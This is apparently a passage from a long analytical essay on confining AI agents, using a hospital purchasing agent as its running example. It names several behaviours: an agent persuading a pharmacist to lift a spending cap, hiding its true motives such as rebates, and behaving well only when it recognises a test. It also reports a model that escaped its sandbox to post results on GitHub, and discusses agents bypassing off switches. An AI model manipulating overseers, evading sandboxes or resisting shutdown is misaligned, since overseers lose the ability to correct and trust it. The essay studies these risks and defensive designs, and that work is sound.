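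Suppose the agent is trying to place a $30,000 order with a supplier that pays rebates. It can't change the payment software, but it can write a page about an expected shortage and ask the pharmacist to lift the $20,000 cap for a day. If she believes the page and lifts the cap, the software will accept the order, and the agent will have got past the confinement even though every part of it worked as designed.

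### How much an explanation can carry

Lampson's arithmetic for leaks also applies to influence. An agent that picks one of N possible messages conveys at most log₂ N bits.

| What the agent sends | Calculation | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | log₂ 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 64 approved orders | log₂ 64 | 6 bits |
| 500 words of ordinary English | 500 words × 4.5 letters × 1 bit | about 2,250 bits |
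| Any text of that length, readable or not | 574 tokens × 16.6 bits | about 9,500 bits |

The pharmacist can read all 64 orders beforehand and strike out any that could do harm, but she can't check explanations this way because 2,250 bits can encode more texts than she could ever list (the number has 678 digits).

The figure for ordinary English comes from *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), in which the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess a text one letter at a time. In one passage, the reader guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly on the first try. Letters that a reader can predict carry little information, and Shannon estimated the average at roughly one bit per letter. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports a similar figure for modern language models, which can compress Wikipedia text to 0.85 bits per character, or about 2,300 bits for 500 words including spaces.

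An agent that didn't have to write natural English could convey more. One of the models studied in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens that average 4.79 characters each. Text as long as 500 English words takes about 574 tokens, and each can carry at most log₂ 100,278, or 16.6 bits.

These capacities limit how many different reactions the agent can choose among. With one bit, it can produce at most two reactions in the pharmacist, however clever it is. But capacity doesn't measure how strongly she reacts or how much damage follows. A false one-bit "yes" to the question "Is this batch safe to use?" could kill a patient, while a page copied from a telephone directory uses thousands of bits and changes nothing.

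Who receives the bits also matters. The agent's 500 daily orders, at 6 bits each, convey up to 3,000 bits, more than a 500-word explanation does. But the orders go to payment software and suppliers, which can't raise the cap.

The experiment in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) allows a comparison between a one-bit answer and an explained one. In it, 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia on a five-point scale from false to true, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Some participants saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw a reason. For false headlines, a deceptive verdict raised belief by about 0.7 points, and a deceptive reason added about 0.3. For true headlines, a deceptive verdict lowered belief by 1.7 points, and a deceptive reason lowered it by another 0.7. In both cases, the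 one-bit verdict accounted for about 70% of the effect. The reasons came from GPT-3, an old model, so a current model's might well add more.

### Evidence on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The experts competed against the AI to persuade online survey participants.

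| Human persuaders | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 8.2 |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

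The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. Asking an AI for a fuller explanation may therefore make an overseer easier to persuade, because the explanation will contain more claims.

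The restricted AI wrote less than a fifth as much per message but still had about 70% of the unrestricted AI's effect. The hospital could therefore expect a 50-word limit on explanations to reduce their influence but not eliminate it.

The study measured open persuasion on an assigned topic, not manipulation of an overseer. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that a misaligned system might sway its auditors, but they didn't test it. None of their participants had authority over the AI, and most of the questions were matters of opinion. The pharmacist can look up a stock count, and she knows more about drugs than most survey participants know about policy. Knowledge helped only a little in the study, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones. The effect on attitudes also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9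 within five to ten months, but that would do little to protect the hospital, since an order goes out on the day the pharmacist approves it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) usefully measures how often a model uses manipulative cues separately from whether people change their beliefs or behaviour. It covers nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants, but these were crowd workers, not people responsible for checking an AI. The closest thing to a direct test is a series of informal games in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to release it. The person playing the AI has won surprisingly often, but a few informal games between people can't establish how a trained professional would respond to a real system.

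### Explanations that reach outsiders

An explanation can also weaken confinement by leaking information. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that explanations can help an outsider copy a model. Reza Shokri and colleagues showed in 2021 that explanations can reveal whether a model was trained on a particular person's data.

The hospital faces a simpler version of the problem. If the agent tells a supplier that it needs a drug by Friday because the only patient with a certain rare disease is arriving, it discloses a medical fact. If it explains that it will pay up to $90 a box, the supplier will not offer $80. The hospital can send the supplier the order and keep the explanation internal. This protects the patient and the hospital's bargaining position, but it does not reduce the agent's influence on the pharmacist.

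### What an overseer loses without explanations

If the pharmacist refuses to read anything the agent writes, she has to set its limits without knowing why it would exceed them. She may then keep a limit that blocks good orders or lift one that was blocking bad ones.

People find it hard to set such limits well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote rules for an agent in advance with people who reviewed its actions case by case. In an initial sample of 94 participants, the written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the agent should have been doing), but only 16 participants wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Participants who reviewed actions case by case still approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions put to them, or 40%. The study is evidence that people set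 limits too loosely, but it didn't vary how much the agent explained, so it isn't evidence that explanations would correct this.

Whether explanations are worth the risk depends on how much a bad approval costs. Suppose the agent asks to exceed its cap ten times a month, and eight of the requests are justified. Refusing a justified request costs the hospital $5,000 in emergency purchases, and granting an unjustified one wastes $15,000. Without explanations, the pharmacist can refuse everything and lose 8 × $5,000 = $40,000, or grant everything and lose 2 × $15,000 = $30,000. Now suppose that with explanations she grants all eight justified requests and a share p of the other two. The monthly loss is

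2 × $15,000 × p = $30,000 × p

If she approves 40% of the bad requests, the hospital loses $12,000 a month, much less than under either blanket policy. But if each bad approval costs $150,000, the loss rises to $120,000, and she would do better to refuse everything and lose $40,000. Reading explanations would then be worthwhile only if she approved less than about 13% of the bad requests.

In this example, relying on explanations can leave the hospital much worse off than refusing every request, though no worse off than granting every request. That suggests treating smaller and larger limits differently. The pharmacist could be allowed to raise the cap to $30,000 after reading an explanation, while nobody who reads the agent's messages could raise it further. A persuasive explanation could still cost the hospital money, but only up to a sum it had chosen in advance.

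### Answers from a short list

A second compromise restricts what the agent can write. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that a question-answering oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and trying to escape, and that at least one possible message would persuade people to release it. The paper's low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have already judged safe, so it can't send that message.

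The hospital could apply this to explanations by limiting the agent to eight reasons, such as "stock covers less than three days" and "the usual supplier has recalled the drug". Choosing one adds 3 bits to the 6 bits of the order. The pharmacist can check each reason against a record, and none contains an argument for raising the cap.

Short answers can become dangerous in combination, however. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a designer who trusts any message of up to 5 bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. Two oracles could supply 5 bits each. Each oracle's 32 possible messages may all be safe, but the designer hasn't checked the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, and the oracles could cooperate to deliver a harmful one. The designer therefore has to verify and reward the first answer before asking for the second. Each oracle must also optimize only for its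 reward for the current answer, since one that planned ahead could spread a harmful message over several answers. The hospital's agent would send 500 nine-bit messages a day, or 4,500 bits, so this condition matters even for a short list.

The list has two other weaknesses, which make it much better at limiting persuasion than at ensuring faithfulness. It can't include reasons that nobody foresaw, such as a flood on the supplier's road, which is when the pharmacist most needs an explanation. The agent can also pick a reason that isn't its real one. She would catch a false claim about stock, but if stock really was low and the supplier also offered a rebate, the agent could truthfully cite the stock and leave out the rebate.

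### Answers that earn nothing when read

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "counterfactual oracle", allows answers of any length and removes the incentive to manipulate the reader. Suppose the hospital asks such an oracle how many boxes of blood thinner the wards will use next week.

1. The oracle writes its answer, and nobody sees it yet.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer, with a probability of, say, 5%.
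3. If the draw erases it, no person ever reads it. An automatic system waits a week, compares the answer with what the wards used, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Otherwise, the hospital shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then does the pharmacist read the answer.

The reward is

R = E × S, with S = −(actual use − answer)²

where E is 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the wards will use 40 boxes if nobody reads the forecast. An answer of 40 has an expected reward of zero, the maximum. An answer of 60, meant to frighten the pharmacist into buying more, has an expected reward of 0.05 × −(40 − 60)² = −20. Whatever effect the larger number would have on her, the oracle gains nothing from it, because it earns nothing when she reads the answer.

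An oracle rewarded in the ordinary way for accuracy can gain by changing the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated 26 companies, each of whose profits became 70% of what they would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the published forecast. If a company would have made 6, a forecast of 10.5 comes true once published, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A counterfactual oracle answers 6, the profit the company would make if nobody read the forecast. A small neural network learned to imitate this oracle. The network's error approached zero when nobody read the forecasts but not when people did, because reading them changed the profits.

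That is a disadvantage for an investor but often an advantage for a hospital. A pharmacist who reads the forecast "insulin will run out on Thursday" wants to know what will happen unless she acts, so that she can try to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about predictions of risk. It also describes a variant in which the erasure happens only in the world model the system uses for planning, so the hospital would not have to throw away real forecasts.

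The design answers questions about outcomes, but the pharmacist wants to know why the agent did something. An automatic system can't score an answer to that unless somebody turns the question into a request for a prediction. The hospital could ask, "How many boxes would the purchasing agent order if no supplier offered a rebate?" After an erasure, software could run a copy of the agent with the rebates removed and compare its order with the forecast. If the agent orders 40 boxes with the rebate and the forecast without it is 25, the pharmacist has learned something about the agent's reasons without reading any persuasive text. She would still have to think of the right question.

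A more basic problem is that the safety argument assumes the oracle maximises its reward, but training can instil a different goal. An oracle that had learned to pursue suppliers' rebates might mislead the pharmacist even if doing so lowered its score. The design therefore removes one motive for manipulation but still depends on alignment to rule out the others. For a single answer, the short list does not depend on alignment, because it removes the dangerous message whatever the oracle's goal.

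### Inspection instead of self-report

Engineers can also learn about the agent's reasons by examining its internal activity. When the agent reports on itself, it chooses both the facts and the words, and it may have learned in training which words please readers. In an inspection, the engineers choose the question and measure the answer. For example, they might suppress the internal pattern associated with rebates and run the same order again. They could then tell the pharmacist that the quantity fell from 40 boxes to 28, rather than pass on the agent's own argument for the order.

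Inspection is therefore better than the short list at detecting rebates that the agent leaves out. In the hint experiments described earlier, when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint only a quarter of the time. A measurement of what changed the answer doesn't depend on whether the model mentions it. But current tools read only part of a model's activity, so finding no sign of a rebate is weaker evidence than finding one.

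The separation between the agent and the reader can also fail. Most pharmacists can't interpret raw measurements, so the hospital might use a language model to summarise them. That summary would be another explanation from an AI system, with the same capacity to persuade. The risk is smaller if the summarising model has nothing to gain from the order, and smaller still if it can only fill in a fixed table. Developers also have to keep these measurements out of training, for the same reason they have to keep probes out.

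### Proofs that a machine checks

Another approach is to send the long explanation to a program that can't be persuaded. In 1997, George Necula introduced a version of this for ordinary software, called proof-carrying code. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys the user's safety rules, and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program. The purchasing agent could attach a proof to each order, and a small checker would tell the pharmacist only whether the proof was valid, so she would receive one bit even if the proof were a million bits long.

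Suppose the hospital needs 40 boxes. Supplier A charges $100 a box but has only 25, and supplier B charges $120 and has plenty. The agent buys 25 boxes from A and 15 from B for

25 × $100 + 15 × $120 = $4,300

and has to prove that no cheaper order exists. If every box cost $120, the total would be $4,800. Buying from A saves $20 a box on at most 25 boxes, so no order can cost less than $4,800 − $500 = $4,300. The agent's order costs exactly that, which completes the proof. If it had bought all 40 boxes from B for the sake of a rebate, it could not have produced a valid proof, however well it wrote. With 300 drugs and 20 suppliers, finding the cheapest order takes much more work, but a computer can still check a proof of this kind quickly.

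People can do some of this checking themselves. Danry and colleagues found that participants were less likely to believe a false headline when the AI's reason didn't logically support it. But a valid argument from false premises would pass both that test and the checker. The proof above assumes that the hospital needs 40 boxes. If the agent has exaggerated the forecast, it can still prove that it paid the lowest possible price, even though 15 of the boxes are unnecessary.

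The proof also shows only that the order meets a rule, not why the agent chose it. This is enough when the rule covers everything the hospital cares about, as it may when comparing prices of identical drugs. But nobody knows how to state "patients will get the treatment they need" precisely enough for a computer to check, so the pharmacist still needs other evidence for the decisions that matter most.

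### An experiment on overseers

To measure the risk, researchers would have to test human overseers with an AI that is trying to get their approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) provides part of the design. In that study, 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions that an agent had proposed. They used four interfaces that displayed different amounts of information, but two of the four arranged identical facts differently, so the effect of presentation can be separated from the effect of the facts.

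To study explanations, researchers could recruit hospital pharmacists and give each of them 12 requests to exceed a cap in a simulated hospital, six justified and six harmful. All the pharmacists would have access to the same stock records. The researchers would randomly assign each pharmacist to receive no explanation, a reason from a short list, the result of an inspection, or the result of a proof check, or to have an open-ended conversation with the agent. They would instruct the agent to be candid in half of the conversations and to win approval in the other half.

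The main measure would be p, the share of harmful requests that the pharmacists approve. The danger of free explanation is how much higher p is when an approval-seeking agent can talk to the pharmacists than when it can give no explanation. The researchers would also need to count justified requests that the pharmacists refuse, since otherwise a group that refused everything would look like the best overseers.

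If pharmacists without explanations approved 40% of harmful requests, as participants did in the study of permissions, researchers would need about 380 independent decisions per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% with explanations. Each pharmacist would make six decisions, which are not independent of each other. If that doubled the number of decisions needed, each group would need about 130 pharmacists, compared with 20 volunteers per interface in the existing design. The study should also follow some of the pharmacists for several weeks, because they may approve a poorly argued request from an agent that has already been right 200 times.

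## What confinement costs in usefulness and in knowledge of a system's goals

Suppose a power cut ruins the hospital's refrigerated drugs overnight. The purchasing agent finds replacements for $26,000, but the payment software rejects the order because it exceeds the $20,000 daily cap. The pharmacist, who could lift the cap, is asleep. Some patients miss their morning doses even though the cap worked as designed.

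The hospital can estimate the cost of such delays. If legitimate orders exceed $20,000 on 18 days a year, and each delay costs $5,000 in emergency purchases, the cap costs 18 × $5,000 = $90,000 a year. A $40,000 cap would delay orders on only two days, at a cost of $10,000, but it would raise the maximum the agent could misspend between weekly reviews from $140,000 to $280,000. The higher cap therefore saves $80,000 a year but adds $140,000 to the loss in any week when the agent wastes its whole allowance. It saves money overall only if such weeks occur less than once every 21 months or so. The hospital can count the delays in its records, but it has to guess how often the agent would waste a week's allowance.

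### What OpenAI's safeguards cost

OpenAI's statements between August and November 2026 give a rough idea of what confinement costs a large developer. Some of the money goes to monitoring and some to isolation.

| Measure | Reported cost | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring of models that use tools | Roughly 20% of the inference compute monitored | Monitoring |
| Pause announced in August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Both |
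| Stronger sandboxes and network controls | "Great cost and delays", with no figure | Isolation |
| Pause in September | 11 days of training and evaluation for the most capable models | Isolation |
| Training without the live internet | No figure | Isolation |

OpenAI says its monitoring adds about 20% to inference compute, the computing power used to run a model, though the overhead varies substantially between workloads. At that rate, a hospital that paid $1,000 a month to run its agent would pay about $200 more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring covers all training and evaluation with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above.

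The one precise figure therefore doesn't strictly measure a drawback of confinement, since watching an agent doesn't restrict it until somebody intervenes. Isolation seems to have delayed OpenAI's work more. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and then decided case by case which work could resume. In mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements.

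The August pause gave OpenAI time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, so the delay can't be attributed to either alone. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes that pause as the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety. The September pause followed an isolation failure, and OpenAI used the time to strengthen containment. In November OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow model releases.

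How much models lose by training without the live internet is harder to judge. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports OpenAI's view that a live connection is useful for teaching models to browse. But according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), models can still learn to browse, search and use applications in the company's stored copy of the web. Engadget reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". If so, the models may lose little ability, though a stored page can't show how a real supplier would respond to an unusual order.

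Partial isolation also needs constant testing. OpenAI at first kept a few connections for services such as logging and authentication. When it used a vast amount of computing power to attack its own defences, it found weaknesses in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Complete physical disconnection would avoid this problem, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that it would require research teams to work on site at data centres around the world. He doubted that the extra security would be worth it (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*).

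### What a sandbox can't show

Confinement also limits what people can learn about a system. If the hospital tests its agent on a copy of the stock records with no suppliers attached, the agent can't open an account with an unapproved supplier. The pharmacist could run 10,000 test orders and learn nothing about whether the agent would open one if it could. If the opportunity came up once in every 2,000 live orders, it would arise every four days.

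The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from internal use in 2026 often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas its predecessors usually stopped and returned to the user. It was once told to report the results of a programming benchmark only on Slack, but it got past its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub, as the benchmark's own rules specified. According to OpenAI, earlier models had given up on that part of the task. Anyone who had watched those models in a sandbox might have concluded that they respected its limits, when they may only have lacked the persistence to get round them.

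Short tests also miss faults that build up over time. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step. A test of 50 steps would catch it about 0.5% of the time, but in a session of 5,000 steps the chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.9999^5000 ≈ 39%

Even replaying a real failure is an imperfect test. OpenAI notes that when it re-ran situations where its model had misbehaved, the model did not always attempt the same thing, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction was inexact.

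A model that recognises a test creates a further gap between measured and real behaviour. If the purchasing agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise as it would in real use, then

measured failure rate = real failure rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If an agent has a real failure rate of 1% but never fails a test it recognises, a developer would measure 0.9% if it recognised a tenth of the tests, 0.5% if it recognised half, and 0.01% if it recognised 99%. A developer who knew what share of the tests the agent recognised could correct for this. But the agent may be more likely to recognise the tests that tempt it to misbehave, and then the correction would be too small.

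Estimates of how often models suspect they are being tested vary widely with the model and the test. AI Productivity, a secondary source that deserves limited weight, reports that GPT-5 predicted it was in an evaluation 10% of the time in standard tests, and GPT-5.1 only 4%. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra mentioned the possibility in more than 40% of samples. These measures aren't equivalent, since a model can mention that it might be in a test without believing it, but the Astra figures are too high for a developer to ignore.

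AI Productivity also reports that models recognised tests less often when OpenAI built the tests from real usage. This is a promising remedy, and it fits OpenAI's finding that improvement on tests built from the long-running model's failures led to safer behaviour in real use. But a developer can collect real usage data only after somebody has used a model outside the sandbox.

### Whether to learn by releasing

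OpenAI concludes that developers should release models gradually. No fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so the company gives a few people access under monitoring, pauses when something goes wrong, and improves the model and its tests before widening access. In the July account, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the new safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access.

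Critics object that releasing a system from confinement is itself dangerous, because some failures can't be undone. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the model's method, and several later record-holders built on it. This did no harm, since the method was a useful discovery. If the post had contained patients' records, withdrawing it would not have made them private again.

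A system could also behave well at every stage because it is waiting for more access, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Thezvi worries about developers patching one incident after another, but accepts that gradual release can work when they use it to find the underlying problem.

Holding a model back also has risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and a developer that never lets anyone use a model learns little about how it behaves in use. The hospital could raise the agent's cap from $200 to $2,000 and then to $20,000, which would limit the possible loss in a week to $1,400, $14,000 and $140,000 respectively. Raising the cap in steps is a good way to find a faulty forecast or a habit of ignoring instructions, which would probably appear while losses were still small, but a poor way to find a goal that the agent would act on only when it could spend $20,000. Gradual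 release therefore makes sense when early failures are likely to be visible and reversible. Otherwise, developers need other evidence.

### Why a system might accept an off switch

A limit is also harder to maintain if the system has a reason to get round it. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a machine with no instinct for self-preservation can have a reason to avoid being switched off, because almost any goal is easier to achieve while the machine is running.

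*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would leave its off switch alone. A robot considering an action can take it without asking, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot wants whatever is good for the person. The person knows whether the action is good, but the robot is uncertain.

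Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a new brand of blood thinner. It thinks the change has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the hospital and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching itself off is worth 0, and acting without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the agent defers to a pharmacist who never makes a mistake, she approves the good change and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent benefits from her power to stop it because she uses that power only when the change would be bad.

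Now suppose she makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, whether the change is good or bad. She approves a good change 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 3

This is still better than acting alone. If she errs 40% of the time, both choices are worth 2.

| Agent's confidence that the change is good | Pharmacist's error rate | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
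|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 3 |
| 60% | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 0% | 8 | 9 |
| 90% | 30% | 8 | 6 |

If the agent is 90% confident that the change is good, it does better by ignoring a pharmacist who errs 30% of the time. If p is the agent's confidence and e is her error rate, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e). An agent that expects the change to be good therefore prefers to defer only when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when she errs less often than the agent expects to. If the agent is 99% confident, she must err less than 1% of the time.

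Sometimes the agent would be right to ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The danger is that the agent may be overconfident. If the purchasing agent is 90% sure of its changes but only 60% of them are good, it will act alone and expect to gain 8. It will actually gain 2 on average, when deferring to the pharmacist, who errs 30% of the time, would have gained 3. She can't use the switch to correct the agent's overconfidence, because an overconfident agent bypasses the switch.

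The original model treats human error more realistically, with mistakes more common when less is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), its incentive to defer is

σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² measures its uncertainty. The average rate at which the person's chance of approving the action rises with its true value is s, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes more certain, σ² shrinks towards zero and only the expected loss from being overruled remains.

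A developer can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then ask about all 500 of its daily orders. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Any uncertainty beyond that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss in usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

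### Where the argument for deference fails

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that the argument works only if the developers have described the agent's uncertainty correctly. In his example, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One agent in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it values the −50 outcome at +54. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The result in the other cases is at most 2, so the average is negative whatever the person tells the agent to do.

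Adding an off switch doesn't help if the agent decides for itself whether to obey, since the faulty agent still expects to gain from the gamble. If the programmers force it to obey, the person can tell working agents to take the safe option and shut down the faulty ones, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if a faulty agent can avoid situations where the person can use the switch, the losses return.

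Carey also considers rewarding the agent for shutting down. A large reward makes even agents that work properly shut down, so they produce nothing. A reward equal to what the agent would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the switch leaves the agent slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the agent slightly better off. He recommends looking for designs whose safety depends on one small, verified component rather than on all of an agent's beliefs and values. The hospital's payment software, which is outside the agent, is such a component.

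Another objection is that the person and the AI may know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that, in this case, even an agent with the right goals, serving a perfectly rational person, may do best by not asking. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its code works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

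| Her system | Value of running old-style code | Value of running new-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, so the average result is 1. If the AI runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. In this game the AI bypasses her for her benefit, but someone who saw only the bypassing could easily conclude that the AI had a bad goal.

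Explanation is a remedy if it is complete. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can communicate everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the person without loss. An AI that can communicate only part of what it has observed may defer less than one that cannot communicate at all. Giving the person more information, or the AI less, can also make the AI defer less.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original game's assumptions about belief and error are typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot would do with any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot still has reason to defer to the human, but only under conditions that developers would have to check.

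Strict limits may also make it harder for an agent to learn what people want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that an agent can't become certain of a person's goal from a choice that would also be best under another goal. Suppose the agent thinks the pharmacist is equally likely to care most about reliability or price. If she cares most about reliability, she will choose supplier A, and if she cares most about price, she is equally likely to choose A or B. When she chooses A, the probability that she cares most about reliability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. If the hospital has approved only supplier A, she has to choose it either way, and the agent learns nothing about her goal from the choice.

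### Obedience and misuse

An agent that accepts every instruction needs limits for a different reason. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider future AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. Such a system may take control from humanity if its goals differ from its designers', because power helps with almost any goal. If it does what its users want, it gives the people who control it enormous power, which they can use for malicious ends. They could not reliably do so with a system that ignored them, so successful alignment can make misuse easier.

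The same problem arises on a small scale at the hospital. Suppose an employee tries ten times a year to have the agent order opioids for him to steal. An agent that follows instructions 60% of the time will place about six of the orders, and one that follows them 99% of the time will place nearly all ten. Payment software that requires a second person to approve opioid orders can stop the thefts however obedient the agent is.

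One reply is that the agent should be aligned with the hospital rather than with whoever is typing, which would give it a reason to refuse the thief if it could recognise him. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that some forms of alignment need not increase misuse, and they regard the conflict as a trade-off that depends on circumstances. But they argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

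The takeover half of their argument is also open to dispute. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin doubts that extreme power generally serves a system's goals better than moderate power does. In response, they say that extreme power probably would serve goals with no limit in time or space better, such as maximising pleasure, and they claim only that the risk is credible. The misuse half doesn't depend on that response, since a thief at the hospital needs only an agent that does what he asks.

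Confinement can fail here too, because somebody controls the limits. If the thief approves opioid orders or can change the payment software, requiring a second approval won't prevent the theft. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore recommend good governance as well as technical controls. Their argument still gives the hospital a reason to keep some limits, even if it could be certain that the agent was obedient.

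### Whether confinement could wrong a system

So far, this section has considered only people's interests. Long, Sebo and Sims (2025), in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, ask what follows if some AI systems have interests of their own, for instance because they can suffer. Many safety measures would raise serious ethical questions if people used them on one another. A sandbox constrains the system, monitoring is surveillance, a realistic test may involve deception, and retraining alters the system's goals. They conclude that protecting people from AI is in moderately strong tension with protecting AI systems that might have interests.

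Nobody has shown that present AI systems have interests, while the harm that an unconfined agent can do to people is well documented, which is a good reason to put people's safety first for now. That doesn't mean the possibility that AI systems have interests can be ignored, particularly as developers build more capable systems and still have no reliable test for whether a system can suffer.

Limiting a being that has interests does not always wrong it. Governments quarantine people who carry dangerous infections, but they have to justify the restriction and shouldn't make it harsher or longer than the danger requires. By that standard, a developer could defend sandboxing a model whose goals nobody can yet verify, but would find it harder to defend keeping the model there if nobody ever reviewed the restriction.

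A limit may not frustrate the system at all. If the purchasing agent shares the hospital's goals and understands that it might be wrong, a spending cap could serve its own aims, much as the off switch does in the game. Some critics would answer that developers gave the agent those aims, and that it may be wrong in itself to shape a being to welcome its confinement. This objection is hard to settle because developers can't avoid shaping a system's goals when they train it.

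Some precautions reduce safety very little. In 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so retiring one of those models need not destroy it. The hospital could also store its old purchasing agent when it installs a new one, and keep the $20,000 cap on both.

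## Whether the three aims are substitutes or complements

Two aims are substitutes if progress on one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. If alignment and explainability are substitutes, it makes sense for a hospital that has just improved its purchasing agent's goals to spend less on explaining the agent's orders. If they are complements, it makes sense to spend more.

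Under the product given earlier for the hospital's yearly loss, all three aims are substitutes, because progress on one reduces the savings from the others. Stopping the agent in half the time saves $40,000 a year, but only $20,000 if better goals have already halved the number of failures. The product assumes that the agent's limits stay fixed, but a real hospital would probably raise the cap for a better agent, and a hidden fault could then do more damage.

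In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a paper dated September 2026 and marked as preliminary, the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris build this adjustment into a mathematical model that includes all three aims.

### The model

The right action is a number θ, called the state, which only the AI observes. It is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the wards need between 0 and 100 boxes of blood thinner a week, θ = 0.4 means that 40 boxes is the right order. The AI prefers θ + b, where b ≥ 0 is its bias. An AI with a bias of 0.2 wants to order 20 boxes too many, perhaps to earn a rebate. If the AI takes action a, the human's loss is (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

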